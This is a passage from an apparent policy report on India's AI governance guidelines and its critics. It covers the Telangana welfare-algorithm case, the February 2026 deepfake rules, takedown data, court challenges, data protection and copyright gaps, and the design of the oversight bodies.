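### Nothing to sue on

The guidelines' fairness sutra says that AI should not discriminate against anyone, but victims of discrimination can't enforce it in court. In *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, a November 2025 critique in The Wire, IFF objects that the guidelines treat unfair or opaque AI as a lapse in "responsible innovation" rather than a legal wrong. It wants AI rules to rest on the constitutional rights to equality, free expression and privacy. In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, Shefali Malhotra of the Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa, expects that without more detail, people with complaints will rarely get meaningful redress.

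The clearest gap in existing law is in private hiring. The legal blog Law and Other Things points out that no statute bars religious discrimination by private employers. The constitutional right to equality mainly binds the state. IFF wants protection from algorithmic discrimination to be "horizontally enforceable", so that one private party could enforce it against another.

The committee answers that existing statutes already cover many harms and that Parliament can fill the gaps one at a time. SCC Online's *Human-centric AI legislative framework in India* argues that the guidelines offer little or no explanation for relying on those statutes. That is too harsh, since the committee did match particular harms to particular laws. The paper makes a better technical point, that the IT Act and the DPDP Act are largely designed for conventional software, which behaves as someone coded it. Nobody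 writes the rule a trained model uses to reject an applicant, so it is harder to prove that anyone intended the result.

Still, the hiring gap is not by itself an argument for an AI law. Law and Other Things asks for a general anti-discrimination statute, similar to a 2016 bill, that would apply whether software or a manager rejected the applicant. This is close to the committee's preference for targeted changes. AI does add a need for outside audits, because one rejected applicant can't see a pattern across thousands of applications. The blog wants the law to enforce those audits too.

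Manish Tewari, an opposition MP, raised another gap in mid-2026, when he asked the government whether chatbots count as intermediaries and so qualify for safe harbour. According to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that the answer depends on the service, on what the AI system does and on the relevant provisions. The guidelines had called for an amendment on this point about nine months earlier. Prasada's reply may state the law accurately, but someone harmed by a chatbot would still have to go to court to find out whether safe harbour applies.

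### Rules that one ministry can make and unmake

*From Guidelines to Law*, a September opinion article by Jeet Pattanaik (2026), gives the government credit for the data protection law, the deepfake labelling rules and the new safety institute. But he objects that almost all of India's AI rules rest on executive rulemaking under the IT Act. A single ministry writes them without a vote in Parliament, which makes them "easy to issue and just as easy to reverse". He cites the March 2024 advisory, which lost its permission requirement after about two weeks.

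Without a binding AI law, companies can't plan around requirements that may vanish, and citizens can't count on the protections those requirements provide. Ministers also decide which subjects to regulate. Sinha, who called deepfakes a politically sensitive issue, observed in 2025 that they were the only issue the government had singled out for regulation. A harm that embarrasses politicians may get a binding rule well before one that affects people with little influence.

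Defenders see the same flexibility as a merit. According to Law School Policy Review (2026), the government says it aims to respond in phases and avoid regulating a technology too early while it is still changing. The ministry could drop a bad advisory in a fortnight, while a bad section of an Act might last for years. Avirup Bose, a professor of competition law, prefers that experts in each sector write their own AI rules. Bose (2026) also warns of regulatory clutter, since a digital competition bill is on the way.

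Parliament has somewhat more say than Pattanaik suggests. The government must lay rules made under the IT Act before both houses, which can change or annul them, although the rules take effect without a vote. It can issue an advisory without laying it before Parliament. Pattanaik's argument is most persuasive for basic protections that people need to rely on for years, such as a right to an explanation. It matters much less for details such as the size of a label, which Indian statutes usually leave to ministries.

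### Samagra Vedika

The critics' main evidence concerns a government system called Samagra Vedika. Telangana, a southern state with more than 30 million residents, uses it to decide who qualifies for welfare. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an Al Jazeera investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024).

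Posidex Technologies first developed the system for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. In 2016 the state tried it on food security cards, often called ration cards, and by 2018 the state was using it for most welfare schemes. A card lets a poor family buy rice at one rupee a kilogram when the market price is about 40. Families do not qualify if they earn above a limit, own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, or include someone with a regular job.

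Samagra Vedika checks these conditions against as many as 30 government databases. The databases record names and addresses in different ways, so the software has to estimate whether two records describe the same person, which is called entity resolution. If a record that matches closely enough breaks one of the conditions, the software tags the family as ineligible. An official makes the final decision, but has to supply reasons and evidence only when going against the system.

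Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. In 2016 the authorities cancelled her family's card, and in 2021 they finally rejected her application to renew it, because her husband supposedly owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, who was still alive at the time, was a rickshaw puller with cancer. The system had confused him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a non-profit, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but then refused her again, wrongly claiming that her family's income was too high. Another woman, Maher Bee, was also excluded over a car, though polio had left her husband unable to drive.

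Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The system can't have caused all of these, since the period starts two years before the state applied it to ration cards. Many of the families were also presumably ineligible.

The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in the Supreme Court. His lawyer argued that an algorithm had cancelled the cards without a hearing, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. The judges said the state should have been more careful, The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports. Their order of 27 April 2022, *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, does not mention an algorithm. The judges told the state to verify in the field all the cards it had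 cancelled under central directives of 2016, and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay.

The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. If the same rate held for the rest, about 37,000 families in total would have got their cards back. The investigation treats 7.5% as the minimum share of wrongful rejections, but the figure is rough because some families may have become eligible only later, and roughly three-quarters of those who lost cards never applied. Nobody knows how many of those who didn't apply had given up.

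Telangana had said that the system tagged the wrong person with a vehicle or house in fewer than 5% of cases. Even a low error rate can harm many people when few people break the rule. If 5,000 of 100,000 families own a car, a system might find 4,500 of them and wrongly assign a car to 2% of the other 95,000, or 1,900 families. It would be right about nearly 98% of all families, yet about 30% of the families it tagged would have no car.

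A stricter standard for matching names would reduce those mistakes but miss more real car owners. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, thinks governments tend to set the standard too loosely because, having paid for fraud detection, they need to show that it catches fraud.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, defended the system, saying that the old in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that departments had found "very high levels of accuracy" when they tested samples. The comparison is fair, because a corrupt inspector can also deny food to someone entitled to it. But outsiders could not test the accuracy claim, because his department refused to release the source code or data formats, saying that the company had rights over them. In *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten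 human rights* (2024), Amnesty International calls such systems opaque and says that the "regulatory vacuum" around them makes their effects extremely hard to investigate.

In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found that two of the women who had sued were eligible for food, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. They still had to wait until the state next issued cards. In January 2024 the state's new government was using the same technology to process new applications, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

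Pattanaik writes that no law required an official to explain or review the decision on Bismillah Bee. This is slightly overstated, because Indian administrative law generally expects a public body to hear people before it takes away a benefit, and the National Food Security Act, 2013 provides for grievance officers. Defenders of existing law can also point out that the Supreme Court ordered a check of the cancelled cards without any AI statute.

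But the order came about six years after the cancellations began, and it took an activist and a senior advocate to get it. The law did not specifically require officials to tell a family which record had counted against it, or to send someone to check before stopping the food. Either step would probably have exposed the mistake about the car.

The case predates the guidelines, but they would have changed little. Their recommendations on explanations and complaints would not have bound Telangana. The guidelines also call for human oversight, which the state already had nominally, since an official signed off on each rejection. They leave enforcement to sectoral regulators, but no such regulator supervises a state's welfare department.

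### State exemptions and facial recognition

IFF wants courts and the public to hold government AI to "the highest constitutional standard". People who distrust a bank's model can try another bank, but they can't choose a different ration office or police force. IFF writes in The Wire that the guidelines give the state no special duties. They don't require a public register of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, a human alternative for essential services, or a tribunal for people whom algorithms have harmed. The committee cites New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments by public agencies, but doesn't propose a binding Indian version.

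Official accounts of government AI tend to focus on savings. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reports that an attendance app in Assam's schools helped remove 400,000 "ghost students", which cut spending on meals, uniforms and textbooks. The entry gives no figure for how many of those students turned out to be real. Telangana made a similar claim about ineligible cardholders, and the Supreme Court later ordered a recount.

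The data protection law is weakest when the state uses personal data. Under section 7 of the DPDP Act, a government body can use personal data to provide subsidies and other benefits without seeking new consent, if the person has consented before or the data comes from an officially notified database. The rights to see and correct one's data mainly cover processing based on consent. Section 17 lifts most of the Act's duties when data is used to prevent or investigate crime. It also lets the central government exempt entire state bodies from the Act on grounds such as security and public order.

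There are good reasons for some of these exemptions. Police can't ask a suspect for consent, and a welfare office has to check claims. The critics object to how broad the exemptions are and to the lack of an independent body to approve or review them.

The same Act amended the Right to Information Act, which citizens use to obtain government records. Officials could previously withhold personal information only if it had no bearing on public activity or if releasing it would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. They can now refuse to release any personal information, though the law still has a general public-interest override. IFF says the change has weakened scrutiny of public systems run by private contractors. The old wording would not have opened Samagra Vedika to scrutiny, however, because Telangana based its refusal on the company's rights. IFF also notes that Digi Yatra, the face-recognition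 system for airport passengers, is outside the information law because a private non-profit runs it.

Police use of facial recognition worries critics even more, because people may never learn that a camera has checked them. The legal paper *Constitutionalizing the Algorithm through Reimagining Legal Accountability in India's AI Governance* lists Delhi's facial recognition surveillance among the systems that have changed how the state deals with citizens, and calls for a rights-based law and independent oversight bodies. IFF goes further and campaigns against any live facial recognition in public spaces.

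The arithmetic is similar to that of the ration cards. If a system wrongly flags one face in a thousand and scans 100,000 travellers to find 20 suspects, it will send police after about 100 innocent people. Officials in Telangana were supposed to check before acting, which weakens the answer supporters could give, that officers would check each alert. A central law would also be constitutionally difficult because policing belongs to the states.

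### What voluntary reports leave out

IFF calls the guidelines' reliance on voluntary reports "trust but verify later" and argues that self-regulation in fast-moving, profitable industries often delays or dilutes accountability. A company that finds its hiring model biased has a commercial reason not to report it, and a company that reports its failures may look worse than one that never tested for them. A regulator who relied on such reports could see few reports of a harm and wrongly conclude that it is rare.

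The committee's argument for penalty-free reports still holds, because people are less candid when they fear punishment. But in Telangana the state volunteered only its success rate, and the 7.5% figure came out because a court forced a recount. A law could make reports compulsory, protect those who file them promptly, and punish concealment more heavily than the original fault.

Urvashi Aneja wrote in India Today in January 2026 that India's techno-legal approach, which builds compliance into technology, "falls noticeably short". *Aligning AI with the Public Interest* (Aneja, 2026) attributes the worldwide lack of firm regulation to geopolitical anxiety, economic competition and corporate influence rather than to AI becoming safer.

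### Testing models before release

The guidelines govern AI mainly through its uses, so nobody has to show an official a general-purpose model before offering it in India. Incidents involving AI agents drew more attention to this gap in September 2026. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes a renewed debate over binding oversight and independent tests of the most advanced systems. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had warned that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation. Chatterjee's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (2026) reports that experts want stronger safeguards, testing and accountability.

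Hospitals and banks can test how well a model does the job they use it for, but they are much less able to find out whether it would help someone attack the power grid, and they have little reason to try. That is the argument for testing the model itself, once, before thousands of businesses build on it.

One reply is that India does not make the most advanced models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think India's more immediate concern is wider adoption and managing its consequences. MeitY can also say that it has already assigned safety testing to the AISI. But the institute has no power to make a developer hand over a model, and Indians can still be harmed by models made abroad.

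India has some leverage because few developers would want to lose a market with more than 900 million internet users, by the Standing Committee's count. Parliament could therefore make independent tests a condition of selling a model there. This would not stop someone from downloading a freely available model from abroad, and it would require testers who can keep up with the developers. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

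### What the critics would enact

IFF would start with the state. It wants a statute that recognises harm from AI as a legal wrong, compulsory tests for unequal effects on protected groups, and offline alternatives in welfare. It also wants public bodies to publish impact assessments, audit summaries and registers of their algorithms. Pattanaik also wants a law that covers the state. Its duties would increase with risk, as in the EU's AI Act, and it would build on India's digital public infrastructure. He would hold the state to the same standard as business, whereas IFF wants a higher standard for the state. The difference matters for welfare because a rule designed for companies may not include a right to keep receiving food during an appeal.

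Other critics focus on what a law could be modelled on or how it could affect other countries. Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, recommends studying South Korea's comprehensive law alongside the EU's. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (September 2026) argues that an Indian law could shape AI safety to India's benefit and set an example for other emerging economies.

The most detailed proposal in Parliament came from the ruling party's own benches. Bharti Pardhi, a BJP member of the lower house, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill on 5 December 2025, by the date in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill*. Thyagarajan, in *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore for misuse*, sets out its main provisions:

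- An ethics committee would review AI for critical decisions, such as those in policing, credit and employment, before anyone deployed it.
- AI surveillance would need the committee's prior approval.
- Developers would have to disclose their data sources, the limits of their systems and the reasons for decisions that affect individuals.
- Anyone harmed could complain to the committee, which could investigate and recommend penalties or remedies.
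- Fines would run up to 5 crore rupees (50 million), and offenders could lose their licence to deploy AI.

The duty to give reasons would have helped Bismillah Bee, if it covered a state's contractor. But the central government would appoint the committee that decides on surveillance, presumably including its own. The committee could only recommend a remedy. Thyagarajan lists race, religion and gender as forbidden grounds of discrimination, but not caste, one of IFF's main concerns.

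Other members have proposed narrower laws. *AI to Deepfake, 50 Private Members' Bills Tabled in RS* (Thakur, 2025) reports that Mausam Noor of the opposition Trinamool Congress introduced a bill in February 2025 to protect employees when their workplaces adopt AI. It was one of nearly 50 private members' bills introduced that day. A year later, the upper house received another, on AI in health and medical education, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Human Health and Medical Education) Regulation Act 2026*. Parliament last passed a private member's bill in 1970, so these bills matter mainly as sources of ideas for the law that the ministry said in July 2026 it would begin to draft.

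Anyone drafting that law would have to decide which of the critics' problems to tackle first, because they call for different measures. Tests of the most advanced models would not have caught the error in Samagra Vedika, which confused two men with similar names, and a register of government algorithms would not show whether a new model can break into a bank's computer systems.

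## Do existing laws stop AI harms in practice?

The drafting committee and its critics disagree about whether India's existing laws can deal with AI. Deepfakes, the committee's main example, are a good test because the government has acted against them more than against any other AI harm. In July 2026 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said existing provisions had so far been adequate for the initial concerns about deepfakes, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The ministry had rewritten some of those provisions by then.

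### Grok and the old rules

The first big case came within two months of the guidelines' release. Around the new year, users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 2 January 2026 MeitY told X to remove the unlawful images, review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours, or risk losing safe harbour. Officials told the press that X's first reply was inadequate. They said that by 11 January the company had admitted its mistakes, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. A few days later X announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.

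This is decent evidence for the committee's view, since the ministry used a statute from 2000 to make a large foreign company act in under two weeks. But Indian law was not the only pressure on X. British and European regulators were also pressing the company, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The women got help only after the images were public. X also acted without a court ruling, so the episode didn't settle whether safe harbour covers images that a platform's own chatbot makes. If it doesn't, the ministry was threatening to remove an immunity that X never had for those images.

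### What the February 2026 rules cover

MeitY published draft rules on AI-generated content in October 2025, two weeks before it released the guidelines. It issued the final amendment to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. So the government was already preparing binding duties for deepfakes when the committee recommended relying mainly on voluntary measures.

The amendment applies to "synthetically generated information". According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), the term covers audio, images and video that someone has created or altered by computer so that they appear real, and that depict a person or event in a way likely to seem "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The test is whether the result could pass as real, so the definition covers a convincing fake made by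 hand in a photo editor but not an obvious cartoon made by an AI model.

The amendment excludes three kinds of work done in good faith:

- routine editing, such as colour correction or compression, that doesn't misrepresent the content
- documents, presentations, and teaching or research materials, unless they create a false record
- changes that only improve accessibility or clarity, such as subtitles

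The definition also excludes text, though Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes that platforms' older duties on unlawful text still apply. If a chatbot writes that someone has a criminal record they don't have, the new rules don't help that person. Satire is harder to classify. A crude parody of a minister is probably exempt, but a realistic one might not be, and the platform has to decide.

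The rules forbid some synthetic content altogether, including child abuse material, sexual images of people who did not consent, forged documents, material that helps someone obtain or prepare explosives or weapons, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Platforms that let users make or share synthetic content must use "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to prevent it. The October draft covered only services that help people create synthetic content, but the final version also covers services that help people share it, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage.

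Other synthetic content must carry a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start if it is audio. The draft required labels to fill at least 10% of the content, but MeitY dropped that figure and let platforms choose the size. Where technically feasible, platforms must also embed permanent metadata that identifies the system used to make the content, and they must not let users remove it. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label any synthetic content before publishing it.

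Checking whether content is AI-generated is the hardest part, because detection tools miss some fakes and flag some genuine recordings. Nishith Desai Associates expects cautious platforms to label too much. If half the holiday videos on a platform carried an AI label, users would learn to ignore the label, even on a forged speech.

### Three hours to remove, and the penalty for missing it

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for platforms.

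| Duty | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or an official notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove nude, sexual or morphed images after a complaint | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve most other complaints that seek removal of unlawful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
| Remind users of the rules | Once a year | Every three months |

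The woman in the earlier example of a sexual deepfake could now expect the platform to take the video down within two hours of her complaint, before most of her colleagues had seen it.

The three-hour deadline, known as a deepfake rule, applies to any content that a court or an authorised official identifies as unlawful, including ordinary text and genuine video. The official's notice must give reasons, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a government information page. MeitY had added safeguards on such notices in November 2025, meant to make removals transparent and proportionate. But three hours leaves a platform little time to check the reasons, particularly if the notice arrives at night.

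A platform that fails in these duties can lose safe harbour, as junior minister L. Murugan reminded Parliament in August (ProKerala's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026)). A large platform fails in them if it "knowingly" permitted or failed to act on forbidden or unlabelled synthetic content. The amendment does not define how much a platform has to know, so it is unclear whether a detection tool's error would count as a failure.

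A platform that removes a post too late risks losing its immunity, but the amendment expressly lets it keep that immunity if it removes a lawful post while complying with the rules. A company that cares mainly about legal risk will therefore remove doubtful posts.

The company whose tool made the woman's video may still escape these duties, since it may not be an intermediary. An MP asked in July whether the government would issue separate guidelines to distinguish AI systems that help users find other people's content from systems that generate their own. Jitin Prasada did not commit to any in his reply, reported in ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). MeitY can't settle this by amending the rules again, because rules made under the IT Act cannot widen the Act's definition of an intermediary.

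### Further proposals

MeitY later proposed that labels on synthetic video stay clearly visible for the entire video. This would keep the label on clips shared from the middle, which lose a label shown only in the first two seconds. The Pioneer still described the change as a proposal in early July 2026, and Prasada's answer later that month mentioned only the February duties of clear labels and traceable metadata. It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the change since.

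MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) gave the public until 14 April to comment on a separate March draft of amendments "strengthening intermediary compliance" with the ministry's clarifications, advisories and directions. If platforms had to follow advisories to keep safe harbour, a demand like the permission requirement of March 2024 could take effect without an act of Parliament or even a formal rule. The ministry also promised to keep all comments confidential, so outsiders can't compare the final text with what companies and civil society groups requested.

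### What the takedown figures measure

Officials sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses for removal between March and July 2026, according to *Cybercrime crackdown* (Ranjan, 2026). State authorities sent about 244,000 of them, or 82%. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre flagged about 51,000, many connected with fraud and investment scams. Many notices go through Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal that sends them to platforms automatically. The published figures don't show how many addresses led to AI-generated content.

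The platforms' own reports are just as hard to interpret. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India in the first half of 2026, 131 times as many as in the previous six months. Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million (Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026)). Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Indian government sent Google 4,006 removal requests in the same period, up 61%, and that the most common reason was defamation.

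Google and Meta were under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain Meta's increase. The companies also count differently. Google counts requests, each of which can name many items, while Meta counts every item. *Meta's content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Fathima Zahra H, 2026) attributes the surge to stricter rules and automated compliance. That is plausible, since Meta's total is about 18 times the number of web addresses that officials sent to all platforms over a slightly different period. A system that searches for copies or similar posts could turn one notice into many removals.

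The government rejects the suggestion that it blocks posts automatically. Mishra (2026) reports in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* that, according to the Press Information Bureau's fact-checkers, Meta asked for the software link to the official system in 2025 and only authorised officers can start a takedown. Both accounts could be true, with an officer sending the first notice and Meta's software carrying out the later steps.

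People also disagree about what kind of content is being taken down. The Press Information Bureau says most takedowns over two years targeted financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, describes film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy's satirical post about a party's position on a bill to redraw constituencies. X restricted it within hours after a request from MeitY. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital-rights group, counted 24 blocking orders connected with that bill. It also found that most of the content taken down after youth protests in May 2026 was political. The protests could explain why the two accounts differ, because takedowns during unrest can be very different from the average over two years.

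The rules may still be useful against deepfakes, but a large number of removals isn't evidence that they work, because the same total could include thousands of fake nude images or thousands of jokes about politicians. Users often can't find out what was removed or why. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user, got no clear explanation of why his video about quotas for women from marginalised communities was restricted. The journalists got no answer to their information request about notices sent through Sahyog, and only one police station replied to their questions to the Delhi police.

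### The courts

The legal basis for many of these notices is section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, under which a platform loses safe harbour if it fails to remove unlawful content after the government notifies it. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials use this section to make platforms take down posts with little transparency or legal recourse. Critics object that by threatening a platform's safe harbour, the government can avoid the procedure set for section 69A, the Act's separate blocking power. The Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog in September 2025.

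Other challenges have moved slowly. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani petitioned the Bombay High Court against Sahyog and the content-blocking rules. In July 2026 Kamra complained that the government had not filed its reply in a case about free speech (Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). On 11 September the court adjourned the case without setting a new date (Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

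A case in Gujarat began from the opposite concern, that deepfakes were spreading unchecked. The Gujarat High Court directed X to join Sahyog, and X asked the court in August to change the order, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In September the Supreme Court paused the proceedings while the government sought to move the case to the Supreme Court (Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*).

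In the newest challenge, Manu Jain of the opposition Congress party's youth wing asked the Delhi High Court in November to review the duty to use automated tools. Jain alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of the party leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for blocking posts, according to Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*. If Jain can prove this, it would be strong evidence that automated compliance suppresses lawful speech.

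Judges have been dealing with cloned voices, fabricated videos and fake endorsements case by case. Verma and Luthra (2026), in *Regulation By Injunction*, see this as courts shaping AI policy before the law has settled. Injunctions can be fast and specific. They suit film stars, whose names and faces have commercial value and who can pay lawyers to look for new copies. A private person would find it much harder to return to court each time a fake video reappeared.

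### Data protection waits until 2027

The government published the rules under the DPDP Act in mid-November 2025, about a week after the guidelines. Pattanaik wrote in September 2026 that the Act was "up and running", but that is only partly right. The government's timetable had three stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Provisions that set up the Data Protection Board; the amendment that lets officials withhold personal information from public-records requests |
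| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, firms that help people give and withdraw consent |
| May 2027 | Consent and security duties; people's rights to see, correct and erase their data; most of the Board's investigative powers and its power to impose fines |

Under this timetable, at the end of 2026 even a fully staffed board could not yet fine an AI company for misusing personal data. That November, MeitY was still listing "readiness" workshops in Hyderabad and Kolkata on the page for its *Explanatory note to Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. The restriction on citizens' access to government records, by contrast, took effect immediately.

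Until May 2027, people have to rely on Section 43A, an older provision of the IT Act. It provides compensation when a company's careless security exposes sensitive data such as passwords or medical records. It was not designed for a developer that deliberately collects millions of ordinary photographs to train a model.

The new Act will not cover some of that training, because it exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself on an open page, and a friend posts one of her at a party. A developer can use the first without her consent, but the Act probably covers the second, since she did not publish it. A developer that copies images in bulk can't easily determine who posted a picture of whom, or whether the person in it agreed.

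If the Act applies, the developer needs consent unless the use is on a short list of permitted uses. The Act has no general exception for a company's "legitimate interests", the ground that many AI developers rely on in Europe. It does exempt research that follows set standards and isn't used to make decisions about particular people. A developer could argue that training a model is research, but a court may not agree when the result is a commercial product. MeitY's committee left these questions to its legal review, and the February 2026 explainer still listed how data protection principles apply to AI development as a gap.

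### Copyright and the right to refuse

Copyright law is in force, but it does not clearly settle whether developers may train on protected works. The Copyright Act permits "fair dealing" for private or personal use (including research), criticism or review, and reporting on current events. This is narrower than American fair use, which lets courts approve purposes that the statute doesn't list. Copying millions of news articles to build a paid chatbot doesn't fit easily into any of the Indian categories.

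The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for using its articles without permission. OpenAI answered that it trains its models on servers outside India and that copyright protects an author's wording, not the facts and patterns a model learns. Book publishers and music companies asked to join the case. A ruling for ANI would give the committee an example of an old law applied successfully to AI, though at a high cost to developers. If OpenAI won because its servers are abroad, Indian authors could have no remedy in India.

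The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright, set up a committee in April 2025. Without waiting for a ruling, the committee published a working paper that December proposing a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and authors could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of the revenue from their models to a central body, which would distribute it to rights holders. NASSCOM dissented, preferring an exception that would allow text and data mining without payment unless authors opted out.

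The amount each rights holder received from the licence would depend on the rate and on how many people shared the money. If the rate were 1% and a developer earned 1,000 crore rupees from its models, it would pay 10 crore. If a million rights holders split that equally, each would get 100 rupees. A news agency with a large archive might get much more under a formula based on volume. Rights holders who objected to the licence would lose the right to refuse it.

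MeitY's committee had favoured an exception for text and data mining, so two government committees reached different answers within about a month of each other. Both proposals would require Parliament to amend the Copyright Act. The need for an amendment supports the drafting committee's preference for targeted amendments over a general AI law, but counts against the claim that the statutes are adequate as they stand. The government's February explainer still listed the use of copyright material in training among the gaps.

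### What better data would settle

The record since November 2025 supports the committee's position most strongly where the harm is a post that a platform can delete. MeitY went from a draft to binding rules on deepfakes in under four months, much faster than Parliament usually passes a statute. But the government's quick switch to binding duties for the AI harm it cared about most also undermines the case for voluntary measures. Nobody could have used the IT Rules to get a rejected job applicant an explanation, because the rules govern intermediaries, not employers.

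Even for deepfakes, the law has to do more than get videos deleted. In a hypothetical year, 1,000 women complain about sexual deepfakes, platforms remove 950 of the videos within two hours, the police register 200 cases, and courts convict five men. The removal rate is 95%, but 99.5% of the complaints led to no conviction. Judging the law would require both figures, as well as the number of videos that reappeared.

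Platforms and the government could publish most of this without a new statute. They could report removals of AI-generated content separately, with the time taken, the authority that requested each removal, and the number of posts restored on appeal. An independent check of a random sample would show how many of the removed posts were unlawful. Data on convictions will take longer, because India's official crime statistics for 2023 came out only in September 2025, and they classify offences by section of the law, which doesn't distinguish a deepfake from a real video. For hiring and credit, even complete complaint data would miss most of the harm, so someone would have to test the models directly, for example by submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's religion or caste.

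## Can the oversight bodies oversee?

Somebody would have to run those tests, collect the results and act on them. The India AI Governance Guidelines divide this work among a coordinating group of officials, a panel of experts, the AISI, MeitY and the sectoral regulators. The main objection is that Parliament has given the new bodies no powers, so they can't demand documents, fine a company or resist the ministry that set them up. Defenders can reply that coordination needs no statute and that the regulators already have the necessary powers.

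### The design on paper

MeitY's committee put the AI Governance Group (AIGG) at the centre and wanted it to be small and permanent. The Principal Scientific Adviser, who runs no ministry, would chair it. The suggested members include five ministries and departments (among them home affairs and external affairs), NITI Aayog and seven regulators or similar bodies, such as the Reserve Bank, SEBI, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board. Including the Adviser's office, that makes 14 institutions, which is a lot for a group meant to be small.

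The group would have five functions:

- coordinate policy across ministries and regulators
- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines, so that firms answer for breaking Indian law
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance
- promote responsible innovation and useful deployment in key sectors
- study new risks, gaps in regulation and the need for amendments

None of these involves investigating a company or deciding a complaint. The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise the group on new capabilities, risks, foreign policy developments and diplomacy. The AISI would test systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It would also update the group on how well companies are complying, but it has no power to make them supply the information.

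MeitY would be the lead ministry for AI overall, and each sector's regulator would remain responsible for enforcement. For finance, the committee names the Reserve Bank and the Ministry of Finance.

If a bank bought a fraud detector from a software firm and a faulty update made it freeze 40,000 genuine accounts on payday, the bank would have to unfreeze them and deal with the complaints. Customers whose complaints it didn't resolve could go to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman. Under the Banking Regulation Act, the Reserve Bank can inspect the bank's records, order it to stop using the detector and fine it. The software firm is not a bank, but the Reserve Bank's 2023 rules on outsourced IT require banks to include inspection rights in their supplier contracts, so its inspectors can investigate the firm too.

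The AISI could test the detector if the Reserve Bank or the bank asked for help. If attackers had tampered with the update, CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, would investigate. The AIGG would later check whether insurers and phone companies use the same detector and whether their regulators know about the fault. MeitY would prepare any amendment to the IT Act.

Only the Reserve Bank and CERT-In could compel anyone to act in the first few days, and both have statutory powers. The design works well here because banking has a strong regulator.

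### The group the government formed

The government took a little over five months to set up the coordinating group. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), an office order of 13 April, gives the group a new name, a new chair and more duties. Nadkarni calls it India's first formal inter-ministerial body for coordinating AI policy.

| | AIGG, as proposed | AIGEG, as formed |
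|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecoms | MeitY, science and technology, telecoms, economic affairs |
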